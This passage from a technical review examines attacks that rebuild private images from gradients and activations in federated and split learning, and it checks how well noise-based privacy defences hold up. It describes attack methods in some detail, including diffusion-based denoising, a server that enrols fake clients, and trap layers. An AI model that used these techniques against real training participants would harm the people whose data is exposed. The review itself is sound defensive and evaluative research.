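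Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested PDP-SGD, a variant intended to add noise in proportion to each parameter. The reconstructions were practically identical to those without any defence. They treat this as a gap between a formal guarantee and its practical effect. A simpler explanation is that the tested version had no formal guarantee, because its formula adds a fixed penalty to the loss and no random noise to the gradient. A message that depends on the data without any randomness can't be differentially private.

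### Attacks that try to remove the noise

Newer attacks use generative models to counteract the noise. Mjölnir, from 2025, cleans the gradient before searching for the image. Hu, Yuan and colleagues, in *Venom*, a 2026 conference paper, describe its three stages. The attacker

1. builds surrogate models to learn how privacy noise alters gradients;
2. uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from the client's gradient;
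3. runs DLG, the original gradient-matching search, on the result.

The attacker has to know what kind of noise the client used, such as Gaussian or Laplace. The method is also slow, taking over nine hours to reconstruct one ImageNet picture on a ResNet in tests by Hu and colleagues. Mjölnir's reconstructions had an SSIM above 0.5 for 30% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1 and 62% at ε = 10, but for at most 2% of ImageNet images at either setting.

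Denoising a gradient can't restore information that the noise has hidden. When the noise is heavy, a diffusion model replaces the missing information with patterns typical of the gradients it learned from, so the attack's search tends towards a typical image.

Meng and colleagues apply the diffusion model to the image instead. Their attack starts from static and lets a public model, trained on faces, turn it into a picture over many steps. At each step, the attacker

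1. estimates the finished picture from the current one;
2. computes the gradient that this estimate would produce in the client's network;
3. finds the change to the picture that would bring this gradient closer to the client's fastest;
4. moves in a direction that mixes this change, with a weight of 0.2, and a random one, with a weight of 0.8.

The random part keeps the result looking natural, which stops the attack from following the noise too closely. The table shows the attack's average PSNR on 256 × 256 pixel celebrity faces, with one image per gradient and a small convolutional network.

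| Variance of the noise | Standard deviation | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 28.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 24.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9.0 |

Laplace noise of the same variance gave almost the same scores. Meng and colleagues set the noise directly, without clipping the gradients or calculating an ε. For a gradient clipped to length 1, the textbook formula at ε = 10 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.484, more than the heaviest noise in the table. The good reconstructions in the upper rows were made under noise far too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

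Even these scores somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve. Under noise, the reconstruction first gets closer to the private image and then drifts towards the distorted version. Meng and colleagues report the best score along the way, but a real attacker wouldn't know when to stop without the original to compare against.

The attack's advantage over older attacks also shrinks as noise grows. Without noise, it beat its closest rival by almost 12 decibels. At a variance of 0.01, it beat GGL by only 1.1 decibels. GGL is the GAN-based attack that Guo and colleagues had shown to produce plausible pictures from pure noise. The diffusion model was trained on faces and the private images were also faces, so part of the score under noise may come from the prior. This matters less without noise, because the same model also reconstructed pictures from ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of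 scenes.

The choice of network affected the attack as much as the noise did. When a ResNet-18 sent its exact gradient, the attack reached a PSNR of only 10.8 decibels on faces, a worse reconstruction than it got from the small network with noise of variance 0.01. Batching images also weakened the attack. On the small network without noise, PSNR fell from 41.1 decibels for one image to 12.1 for a batch of eight.

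### Venom's success rates and the Gaussian bound

Venom, the attack that Hu and colleagues propose, involves no search. It uses the gradient of the network's last layer, which must be fully connected. The attacker

1. divides each class's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which without noise would give the activations entering the layer;
2. averages the results from the classes with the largest gradients, to avoid dividing by small numbers, and smooths the average;
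3. estimates how noisy the activations are from how much the smoothing changed them;
4. feeds the activations and this estimate into a trained network, which produces the picture in one pass.

The last network is called "liquid" because its internal state adapts to the estimated noise. Hu and colleagues train it on auxiliary images, after adding privacy noise to the images' gradients. They say the attack needs no knowledge of the noise, but this applies only after training. Once trained, Venom takes less than a second per image.

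A reconstruction counts as a success if its SSIM is above 0.5. DLG scored 0% on every dataset at every ε. The table gives Venom's success rates. Two of its columns use the Gaussian bound in reverse to show how often one fixed picture, chosen without seeing any gradient, would have to pass the same test for Venom's rate to be possible. The calculation assumes that the client clips one image's gradient to length C and adds the textbook noise for a sensitivity of C.

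| Dataset | Venom, ε = 1 | Fixed picture would need | Venom, ε = 10 | Fixed picture would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 86% | 99% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 65% | 88% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 57% | 88% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 7% | 45% | 1.4% |

At ε = 1, the noise leaves so little information that an attacker can do only slightly better than a blind guess. Venom's CIFAR-10 result would therefore be possible only if a single picture resembled about two-thirds of the dataset's photographs. That seems very unlikely, since Venom's average PSNR at this ε was 21.8 decibels, while a plain grey square scores about 12. Hu and colleagues don't report how well a fixed picture, or their trained network without a real gradient, would score.

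A good prior can't explain the result either. Hu and colleagues tested 50 images per dataset. An attacker who had those exact images and only needed to pick the right one would be right 2% of the time by guessing blindly, and the noisy gradient could raise that to about 3%.

The division in Venom's first step points to the same problem. With C = 1 and ε = 1, the textbook noise on each bias gradient has a standard deviation of 4.8, while the true bias gradient can't be larger than 1. The attacker would be dividing one random number by another, and choosing the classes with the largest gradients would mostly select those with the most noise.

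Papers often quote the textbook noise formula without its limit on ε. *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) does this, but the resulting error is far too small to explain these success rates.

The sensitivity is a much more likely explanation, since Hu and colleagues give two versions of it. The algorithm that prepares their training data scales the noise to C, which is also the scaling used for the table. Elsewhere they give the sensitivity as 2C/m, where m is the size of the smallest client's dataset. The second version is correct for an average of m clipped gradients, because replacing one record changes the average by at most 2C/m. But the attacks in the experiments target the gradient of a single image, which isn't averaged with anything.

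Dividing by m makes the noise m/2 times weaker than the table assumes, and a small m would be enough to explain the results. If a fixed picture succeeded 1% of the time, an m of 28 would allow a success rate of 72% at ε = 1. The m used in the experiments is unknown, but DLG's results also suggest weak noise. Although DLG uses no prior, it averaged 15.2 decibels on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, which is better than a grey square. Hayes and colleagues also tried a search without a prior, which needed an ε above 1,000 on the same dataset.

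The reported results also contain a mistake, because the success rates and average SSIMs can't both be right for the same set of images. On ImageNet at ε = 5, 28% of Venom's reconstructions counted as successes, with an SSIM above 0.5. Even if all of those were perfect copies and the rest scored exactly 0.5, the average would be 0.64, below the reported 0.659.

Venom appears to recover more than the older attacks from gradients with the same noise, and to do so much faster. But its results don't show that correctly scaled noise fails at ε = 1 or ε = 10. They would be much easier to interpret if the paper also reported the standard deviation of the noise alongside the length of the clipped gradient, and the trained network's score when it receives pure noise.

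### An active server against local noise

The same division by m appears in an attack by an active server, for which all the numbers are available. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports recovering images from clients that clip and perturb their own gradients at ε = 10.

Noise and clipping together defeat the brightness-bin attack of Fowl et al. Each image activates many neurons, which gives the gradient a very large norm. Clipping then shrinks the gradient, and the noise hides what remains. You et al. redesign the layer so that each image affects only one neuron. The neurons still have identical weights and staggered biases, but the layer passes on only its smallest positive output. With a batch of 16 images and 1,024 neurons, at most 16 neurons have a nonzero gradient.

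The server adds several other components to the model it sends:

- a public image-segmentation network blanks out the background of each photograph, so that clipping shrinks the main subject less;
- extra weights, whose true gradient is always zero, reveal the strength of the noise;
- 500 copies of each bias gradient let the server average out most of the noise in the number it divides by;
- a further layer records each image's average, variance and smoothness, which the server uses to refine the reconstruction.

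Finally, the server sets any pixel that could plausibly be noise around zero to exactly zero, which cleans the blank background.

On ImageNet photographs in batches of 16, the reconstructions averaged 28.5 decibels, compared with 5.0 for the original bins and 8.2 for random pixels. But You and colleagues compare the reconstructions with the masked photographs rather than the originals, so every background pixel that the server correctly blanks counts as a perfect match. A plain black picture would have been a more useful baseline than random pixels.

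The noise was also very weak. Its standard deviation was 2C/(mε), which is 0.002 for C = 10, m = 1,000 and ε = 10. Dividing by m isn't justified, because the client clips the gradient of the whole batch to a length of 10, and one image could account for nearly all of that gradient. At ε = 10 and the paper's δ of 0.01, the textbook noise for a gradient of that length has a standard deviation of about 3.1, more than 1,500 times as much.

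Comparing the total length of the noise with that of the gradient would have been misleading here, because the server concentrated the images in 16 neurons. The server's special layer has about 308 million weights, so even noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 has a total length of about 35, well above the gradient's maximum of 10. But if the 16 neurons shared the full length of 10 equally, each colour value would have a gradient of about 0.006, three times the noise. With a standard deviation of 3.1, the noise would be about 500 times larger than that gradient, and the pixels would be unreadable.

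The attack shows that a server can design a network to exploit weak noise, but it doesn't invalidate local DP. It also depends on the client accepting a model with several unusual layers. You et al. say they aim to show the danger of not verifying the model, and they list detection by clients among the possible defences.

### Fake clients and distributed noise

Boenisch and colleagues exploit a real gap in the guarantee that a client receives. They study secure aggregation with distributed DP. With M clients in a round, each one's share of the noise has a standard deviation of

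σC / √(M − 1)

When each client adds only a share of the noise, the total noise is enough only if nearly all the clients are honest. But the server decides who takes part, so it can select one real client and M − 1 fake ones that all send zeros. The total is then the real client's gradient with only that client's share of the noise, and the server obtains it without breaking the cryptography.

Each client normally adds less noise when a round has more clients, so a client whose peers are all fake loses more protection in a larger round. Suppose the intended noise gives ε = 1 for a single release, so that an attacker with 1,000 candidate images picks the right one at most 0.2% of the time. If 99 of 100 clients are fake, the noise is about ten times weaker and the limit rises to about 15%. If 999 of 1,000 are fake, the limit is above 99.9%.

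A company that runs a federated learning system can feasibly enroll fake clients. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to the training of the company's phone keyboard. A server could use fake clients in only a few rounds and follow the protocol in the rest, which would make the attack hard to notice and leave the model useful.

The server recovers the images using the trap weights described earlier. These often isolate the same image at many neurons, in some cases up to 70 of 1,000, with different noise at each one. The server groups similar noisy copies and averages each group, which cancels much of the noise. The attack also recovers text, using the same nearest-embedding lookup as DLG.

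In one test, each of 50 clients held 20 images. When the target was the only honest client, the server could isolate 86.7% of its images. That share fell to 40% with 10 honest clients and to zero with 40, mainly because the other honest clients' images overlapped with the target's in the total.

The noise in these demonstrations was weak even before the server interfered. Several of the pictures come from tests with σ = 0.1, where the intended total noise is a tenth of the clipping bound. That guarantees almost no privacy, even if everyone is honest. The pictures are therefore weak evidence about systems with strong noise, but the argument about fake clients applies at any noise level. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise on their own.

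### What the noise costs in accuracy

Adding enough noise locally makes models perform much worse. You et al. collected the worst results from two earlier systems with local noise. In one, accuracy was 24% lower than without noise at ε = 10 and 52% lower at ε = 1. In the other, the loss was 57% higher at ε = 10. They took their noise formula from the same line of work, so noise scaled to a single client's whole message would probably reduce performance much more.

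Noise reduces accuracy far less when one party holds all the data and trains only a small part of a network. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues trained three models to tell photographs of hot dogs from photographs of other food. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch, but for ResNet-50 and DINOv2, a newer vision transformer, they kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a new final layer. The table shows test accuracy.

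| Model | No noise | ε = 50 | ε = 25 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 58.4% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-50, last layer only | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| DINOv2, last layer only | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

The small network was barely better than guessing, so we can learn little from its row. The other two rows show that a good pretrained model can lose very little performance at ε = 8. This is partly because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, and a final layer for two classes has only a few thousand, compared with millions in a whole network. Training only the final layer also gives attackers less information, since the client shares no other gradients.

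These figures don't come from a federated system, where local noise would reduce accuracy more, and the attack that failed at ε = 8 was tested on a different network and dataset.

Comparisons at equal ε can also mislead because papers define ε differently. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues use it for the privacy loss of a whole training run, while others use it for a single message. Two systems with the same ε can therefore add very different amounts of noise, and the one with less noise will naturally have the more accurate model.

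### Aiming the noise

Some defences try to reduce the cost by adding noise only where they expect it to hurt an attacker most. Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, start from the idea that a classifier relies mainly on coarse patterns, while reconstruction needs fine detail. After training locally, each client

1. picks one example from each class and uses Grad-CAM, a method for explaining predictions, to rank the channels of every convolutional layer by importance;
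2. selects the top 10% of channels;
3. converts their weights into frequencies with a Fourier transform;
4. adds noise to the high frequencies, converts the result back into weights and sends the model to the server.

Wang and Su tested this on a ResNet-18 against the *Inverting Gradients* search and GIFD, which searches the intermediate layers of a GAN. On CIFAR-10, GIFD's reconstructions had a PSNR of 20.4 decibels without a defence, 11.2 with TIP and 10.3 with ordinary noise on all the parameters. Reconstructions were slightly closer to the original images with TIP than with ordinary noise in all six combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.2 to 1.3 decibels. But the model learned faster with TIP and reached a higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.

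The tests used ten images from each dataset and two attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about TIP could ignore the noisy channels and match only the others, which the client sends without noise. The server doesn't know which channels the client chose, but it could estimate their importance with its own copy of the model, or look for unusually large changes. Losing 10% of the channels may not hinder a search much. In the GoogLeNet experiment by Du and colleagues, a search using only 2% of the gradient did better than one using all of it.

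TIP also provides no DP guarantee, because that would require noise on everything that depends on the private data. Wang and Su use a DP formula, with an ε of 5 per round, only to set the strength of the noise. It isn't clear either that TIP spares the low frequencies. Its formula for selecting frequencies adds noise to every frequency more than 0.5 from the centre of the grid. In a 3 × 3 kernel, the size that ResNet-18 mostly uses, the centre falls between grid points and all nine frequencies are more than 0.5 away, so the formula, taken literally, adds noise to all of them.

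Noise aimed in one direction can come with a privacy guarantee when the private value changes the message only along that direction, as with the yes-or-no labels that GradPerturb protects in split learning. Changing an image's thousands of values can move the gradient in thousands of directions, so noise in a few of those directions leaves the rest exposed. Hu and colleagues suggest targeting the division that Venom relies on by adding correlated noise to the weight and bias gradients, but they haven't tested this.

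## Noise on activations in split learning, tested against attacks

Papers on split learning use the term "differential privacy" for two different defences. One adds noise to the client's weight updates. The other adds noise to the activations, and only this one changes the message that an attacking server tries to invert. Maity's code for *Accurate Split Learning on Noisy Signals*, a 2026 study, includes a script for film reviews with a switch for each defence. The "disable-dp" switch turns off the optimiser that perturbs weight updates, while "enable-dp" adds noise to the activations that cross the split.

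### Noise on the client's weight updates

Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, tested the first defence against FSHA. In this attack, introduced by Pasquini and colleagues, the server trains the client's layers to produce activations it can decode. For this defence, the client clipped the gradients of its weights and added noise to them before each update, but added no noise to the activations it sent. The table shows the results on MNIST.

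| ε | Training steps | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | Fairly accurate |
| 10 | 10,000 | Poor, but the error was still falling |
| 10 | 100,000 | Very accurate |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | Much less accurate, but the error was still falling |

Gawron and Stubbings conclude that this kind of noise can at most delay the attack. The noise has to leave the client's layers trainable for the model to be useful, and the hijacker needs nothing more. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that errors are low at any ε, which the run at ε = 0.5 doesn't show.

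Even a very small ε would not protect the activations. Differential privacy on the weights limits what the weights, and anything computed from them alone, can reveal about a training record. But the client computes its activations, f_c(x), from both the weights and the private image x. If the client's layers have random weights and never train on private data, the weights reveal nothing about the data, so ε is zero. A server that knows the layers can still try to invert every activation it receives.

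The attack depended on suitable public data. When Gawron and Stubbings removed bags from the public part of Fashion-MNIST, the attack without noise reconstructed some private bags as shoes. With noise, it produced blurred but roughly correct shapes. They also reduced celebrity photographs to a few principal components before training, which made the reconstructed faces unidentifiable, though some distinctive features might survive.

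### Noise on the activations themselves

A client can give its activations their own differential privacy guarantee by treating its layers as a function and adding noise to the output. *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti, 2023) adds the textbook amount of Gaussian noise, which depends on the function's sensitivity, the largest possible distance between the activations of two inputs. A network's layers often put no limit on this distance, so the client has to clip the activations. If it clips them to a maximum length of C, the sensitivity is 2C, because two images' activations can still point in opposite directions.

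This guarantee conflicts with the purpose of the activations, because it makes any two images hard to tell apart, while the server must distinguish a three from an eight. Classifying a digit from one noisy message is the same task as an attacker's choice among ten candidates, so the Gaussian bound on reconstruction also limits the server's accuracy. At ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, the limit is about 19% for ten equally common digits.

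Pham and colleagues report much higher accuracy at ε = 2. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST with five clients and split it after the first pooling layer. Accuracy was 99.2% without noise and averaged 73.4% when all five clients added noise. An accuracy of 73.4% is possible only if the noise was at least four times weaker than the textbook formula requires at that δ, perhaps because the sensitivity was set too low. The result shows how much moderate noise reduces accuracy, but it isn't evidence that a model can be this accurate with a real ε of 2 on each activation. The accuracy limit applies to predictions from noisy activations, so a client that could run the finished model on clean ones might get higher accuracy.

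The server also has to train on noisy activations. When only one of the five clients added noise, that client's accuracy was 66.3%, because the server learned mostly from clean activations. Pham and colleagues therefore have the server copy incoming activations, add extra noise to the copies and train on both.

Pham and colleagues found that the client gets the best balance between accuracy and protection by adding noise at or near the split. Noise on the input degraded reconstructions more, but it also lowered accuracy much more. In their survey of split learning, Khan and Michalas likewise conclude that noise on activations reduces leakage but significantly lowers accuracy.

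Combining activations from several clients can reduce the noise required. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning with Vision Transformers using Patch-Wise Random and Noisy CutMix* (2024) describes a system in which a separate mixer selects the patches of activations that each client contributes to a combined example. At ε = 1, the mixed activations needed about a quarter of the noise variance that unmixed ones did.

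### A bound based on Fisher information

In *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022) use Fisher information to directly limit how accurate a reconstruction can be. Fisher information measures how much a small change in one input changes the noisy message, whereas differential privacy compares all possible inputs, however different they are.

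Suppose an image has a single pixel x and the client sends z = 3x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.6. The Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the noise variance, 3²/0.6² = 25. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased attacker, whose guesses are right on average for every possible x, has an average squared error of at least 1/25, or 0.04. Dividing z by 3 achieves this error, because it leaves x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.2² = 0.04.

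A real image has d pixels and the client sends many activations. The calculation then uses the slope of every activation with respect to every pixel:

dFIL = (sum of the squared slopes) / (d·σ²)

average squared error per pixel ≥ 1/dFIL

dFIL stands for diagonal Fisher information leakage. It falls as noise is added and rises with extra activations that respond to the image, which fits the earlier finding that wider networks leak more. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the client's layers completely. It requires those layers to be smooth, so a client would have to replace ReLU with a function such as GELU.

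The bound's weakness is that it applies only to unbiased attacks. In the one-pixel example, raising the noise to a standard deviation of 6 raises the bound to 4, which is far too high for a pixel between 0 and 1. If pixels vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an attacker who ignores z and always answers 0.5 has an error of only 0.04. Nearly all practical attacks are also biased, because they favour smooth images or use a decoder trained on similar ones.

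Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, add the attacker's prior using the van Trees inequality:

average squared error per pixel ≥ 1/(average dFIL + P)

Here P measures how much the attacker knows beforehand. If pixels follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, P is 1/τ². In the example, τ = 0.2 gives P = 25. With the original noise, the bound falls from 0.04 to 1/50, or 0.02, and the attacker can reach that error by averaging z/3 with 0.5. With the heavier noise, the bound falls from 4 to 0.0396, just below the error of 0.04 from answering 0.5 every time.

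Maeng and colleagues tested both bounds on artificial data with 784 normally distributed values per record. An unbiased attack matched the first bound. An attack that used the prior beat the first bound but not the second.

For real images, P has no simple formula, so the paper estimates it from samples. An estimate that is too low makes the bound wrong, and the paper advises treating the bound as a guideline in such cases. This limitation is serious because a good generative model may capture structure that the estimate misses. The second bound also covers only the average image, since an attacker can always be right about one particular image by guessing it.

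### Setting the noise by Fisher information

A client can choose a target for 1/dFIL and calculate the noise required. Maeng and colleagues (2022) also changed the network to reduce the noise needed. They added a layer that reduces the number of activations before the split, and trained the client's layers so that small changes in the image would have less effect on the activations, relative to the activations' size. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 that reached 93.08% without noise.

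| Split after | Target 1: noise only | Target 1: both changes | Target 10: noise only | Target 10: both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.26% | 24.27% | 9.86% | 13.57% |
| Block 4 | 58.84% | 91.95% | 17.75% | 86.93% |
| Block 6 | 93.05% | 90.80% | 91.33% | 90.24% |

Adding enough noise to protect the image after the first convolution left the classifier little better than guessing. After block 6, the activations already responded so little to individual pixels that meeting the target of 1 took hardly any noise. Deng, Lu and Duan likewise report in *InfoDecom* that defences tend to reduce accuracy more when the client has few layers.

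Maeng and colleagues attacked these networks with a search that had access to the client's layers and favoured smooth images. At a target of 10, it recovered nothing recognisable at any split. When the split came after block 6, it failed however little noise there was, which may reflect the limits of the search. Zhu and colleagues used SDAR, an attack that trains a decoder, to recover recognisable images from deep splits of a different ResNet.

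The targets also sound safer than they are. Maeng and colleagues rescaled the pixels to a variance of 1, so always guessing the average image gives an error of about 1. A target of 10 means that an unbiased attacker does ten times worse than that. If the pixels were independent and normally distributed, the second bound would be 0.91 at a target of 10 and 0.5 at a target of 1. Neighbouring pixels in real images are similar, so an attacker can average out much of the noise and may get an error below these figures.

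The experiments use a finished model, and the client sends it each image once. During training, the client sends the same image repeatedly. Fisher information from messages with independent noise adds up, so after 100 passes a target of 10 would fall to about 0.1 if the slopes stayed the same. An active server could weaken the protection further by training the client's layers to have steeper slopes. The client would have to recalculate the noise as its layers changed.

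### From Fisher to Shannon information

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, extend this work using Shannon entropy. They define leakage as −H(X̂|X), where H(X̂|X) is how uncertain the reconstruction X̂ remains when the true input X is known. A consistent attacker has low entropy and therefore high leakage. They prove that the average squared error per pixel is at least

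exp(2·H(X̂|X)/d)/(2πe)

The entropy calculation assumes that the strongest attacker reaches the Cramér–Rao bound with normally distributed errors. The limit is then 1 divided by the geometric mean of the Fisher information in each direction, whereas dFIL uses the ordinary mean. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the message carries Fisher information of 100 about the first and 1 about the second. The ordinary mean is 50.5, so the dFIL limit is 0.02. The geometric mean is 10, so the new limit is 0.1. The best unbiased attacker has an error of 0.505, because it does badly on the second pixel, so the new limit is closer but still loose.

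Deng and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit for other measures of error, which applies when the possible inputs are a minimum distance apart. They report that their measure agrees well with the success of actual attacks.

Like the first Fisher bound, their calculation covers only unbiased attackers, although they suggest adding a prior as Maeng and colleagues do. The definition doesn't suit biased attackers. An attacker who always returns the same picture has no uncertainty, so the formula gives infinite leakage even though the attacker has learned nothing. The result also limits an attacker only if the client adds random noise to the activations it sends. If the client sends exact activations and the noise exists only in the calculation, the result can still rank networks by how much they leak.

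### Dropping activations at random

Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*, combine noise with randomised response, which replaces true values at random with a known probability. Their activation function, R³eLU, takes the place of ReLU at the split. The client

1. keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero;
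2. clips them so that their absolute values add up to at most C;
3. sets each value to zero with a probability of up to one half, keeping large values slightly more often;
4. adds Laplace noise of scale 2KC/ε to the values it keeps, and replaces any negative results with zero.

The clipping comes after the client's layers, so it limits the effect of any input even if a hijacking server has retrained those layers. Noise on the weight updates does not provide this protection. Mao and colleagues apply a similar procedure to the returned gradient to protect the party with the labels as well.

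The noise can be much larger than the values it is added to. With K = 10, C = 1, and an ε of 1 for each of the two random steps, the client keeps the largest value 52.5% of the time and the smallest about half the time. The Laplace noise on each value it keeps has a standard deviation of 28, while the true values add up to at most 1. If the clipping works as Mao and colleagues describe it, noise of scale 2C/ε would be enough, so the extra factor of K makes the noise ten times larger than necessary here.

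They report that R³eLU did better than existing defences in most of their tests, which included recommendation models and hijacking attacks. But the ε applies to a single message, so the guarantee for a whole training run is weaker.

### Whether denoising also helps the attacker

A server that can learn well from noisy activations might also be able to reconstruct images from them. Xu, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Split Learning on Noisy Signals*, propose two ways to improve learning from noisy activations. Scaling multiplies the activations by a number below 1, and random masking keeps only a random share of them. Xu and colleagues report that networks trained this way were almost as accurate with high noise as with none, and resisted a leading reconstruction attack better than networks trained with noise alone.

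The examples in Maity's code use noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, together with a scaling factor of 0.1 or a mask that keeps 10% of the values. Noise alone gives an average squared error of 0.49. If a typical activation has a size of 0.23, multiplying the noisy value by 0.1 reduces the error to about 0.05, which is almost the same as replacing every activation with zero. Each scaled value therefore carries very little information, but a network can still classify the image by combining many of them.

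A server that knows the scaling factor can undo the scaling, so scaling neither protects the image nor gives an attacker anything new. Masking removes information only if the client does it before sending, because a server that does the masking itself has already received the complete noisy activations. Even with client-side masking, each pass through the data exposes a different random 10% of positions. After 20 passes the server would have received about 88% of the positions at least once, though the values change as the client's layers train.

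Something else must therefore explain the better resistance that Xu and colleagues found. The client's layers may have learned to discard more detail, or the attack may have worked poorly on the new format. If an attacker trains a decoder on activations with the same kind of noise, the decoder will learn to correct for it, just as the server in Pham and colleagues' experiments adapted to noisy clients. Denoising could also indirectly help some passive attacks, such as PCAT and SDAR, which use the server's trained layers as a guide to the client's and might work better when those layers are better trained.

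The split point also affects how useful the result is. By default, the code splits the network at the last layer, so the client runs nearly the whole model.

### Reshaping the activations instead

Some defences change the form of the activations instead of relying on noise. A client can multiply its data by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the data without changing distances, and adjust its first layer to match. It then sends exactly the same activations as before, so a server with no prior knowledge of which inputs are likely can't tell the original data from the transformed version. *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024) uses this idea to prove that such a server can't reconstruct the inputs, even if the client has only one fully connected layer. It also reports that the UnSplit and FSHA attacks failed against networks built only from fully connected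 layers. The proof doesn't cover attackers who know that a photograph is far more likely than a scrambled version of it.

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) discards part of each activation vector. The client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix, which shortens them while roughly preserving the distances between examples. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the client sends between 128 and 512 numbers instead of 4,096. With five clients and 100 passes through the data, the smallest setting reduces traffic from 152.6 to 4.8 gigabytes. Cihangiroglu and colleagues report that the method weakened leading attacks by up to a factor of seven and kept 97.3% of the original accuracy.

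A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 128 numbers can't determine it without a prior. But Cihangiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a generative model may need far fewer measurements than there are pixels, and they claim no formal guarantee. The projection adds no noise, so an attacker with a good copy of the client's layers and a list of candidate images could check each one against the message and would probably identify the right one.

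LightSplit also trains the client to give images of the same class similar activations. This hides differences between individual images but could expose their labels. Cihangiroglu and colleagues use the U-shaped arrangement, which keeps labels private, but grouping the activations more tightly by class should make it easier for the server to infer the labels by clustering.

*DiffusedSplitFed* (Shiranthika and Saeedi, 2026) trained a network to outline structures in medical images, such as skin lesions, parts of embryos and fetal heads. In the simplest version, V3, the client adds a random amount of noise to its activations and passes them through a small denoising network before sending them. The table compares V3 with ordinary split training. Accuracy is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1, and the attack columns show PSNR in decibels.

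| Images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, V3 | Attack, ordinary | Attack, V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.887 | 0.903 | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Embryos | 0.887 | 0.898 | 20.2 | 17.5 |
| Ultrasound | 0.878 | 0.886 | 17.5 | 15.6 |

The attack was strong in one respect, because it trained a new decoder for each defence on pairs of activations and original images. But it used only activations from the first of ten rounds. The denoising network is trained to reproduce the clean activations, so it may restore more detail in later rounds as it improves.

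Choosing the amount of noise at random gives attackers another opening. In each pass, the client picks a noise level from 1 to 1,000, and at levels up to 100, at least 94% of the signal's original strength remains. Over ten rounds of 12 passes, the client would send each image's activations about 12 times at these low levels. An attacker could look for those messages and ignore the noisier ones. Shiranthika and Saeedi did not test attackers who use several rounds or know the noise schedule, and they claim no formal privacy guarantee.

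*DiffusedSplitFed* also tests clipping the activations and adding Gaussian noise. With a clipping threshold of 1, accuracy on skin lesions fell to 0.763 at a standard deviation of 0.005 and to 0.358 at 0.3. On embryos, it fell to 0.849 and 0.228 at the same noise levels. If the threshold limits the length of each image's activations, even the heavier noise gives an ε of about 50 for a single message at δ = 0.00001. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much Gaussian noise would stop the attack, or whether *DiffusedSplitFed* gives better accuracy for the same protection.

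### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Noise on the weight updates at ε = 10 would have looked like a working defence if Gawron and Stubbings had stopped after 10,000 steps. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) examines mistakes of this kind in four sets of experiments from one research programme. In one set, the decoy system passed its privacy test because the test did not cover the returned gradients.

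In another case, a mistake in the code shifted the labels by one token, so the experimenters gave the attack the activations for one token but scored it on whether it named the next. A low score seemed to show that the activations hid the text, but nobody had measured how well the attack could recover the current token. Politis and Pappas classify the claim of resistance as invalid, which does not mean that the defence failed.

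They recommend calibrating each probe, a small model trained to predict something private from the messages. It should succeed on unprotected messages and find nothing when the labels are shuffled. If a probe fails on unprotected messages, its failure on defended ones is not evidence that the defence works. In experiments on 19 configurations, only 4 of the 24 required probes passed calibration, but those four found leaks in 13 configurations. The other six configurations failed because the model became too inaccurate or gained too little from the server's layers, and their privacy was not determined.

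The researchers then rebuilt the probes and tested seven configurations that used noise or quantisation, which rounds activations to a few possible values. The limit for a probe's advantage over its baseline was 0.02. Probes that predicted the type of the next byte of text had an advantage of 0.097 to 0.112 in all seven configurations, and probes that estimated how much punctuation a passage contained had an advantage of 0.79 to 0.89. The protected activations therefore still carried private information, although these probes didn't reconstruct the text. Two configurations, which rounded activations to one or two bits, also lost too much accuracy.

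A weak estimate of leaked information, like a weak attack, can make a defence look stronger than it is. Some papers report the mutual information between inputs and activations, which they estimate by training a network to find a connection between the two. The usual method gives only a lower bound. Politis and Pappas describe a client that sends one of 256 equally likely values unchanged, which reveals all 8 bits to the server. If the network used for the estimate always outputs zero, the estimate is zero bits.

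## Noise and mixing applied to the training inputs

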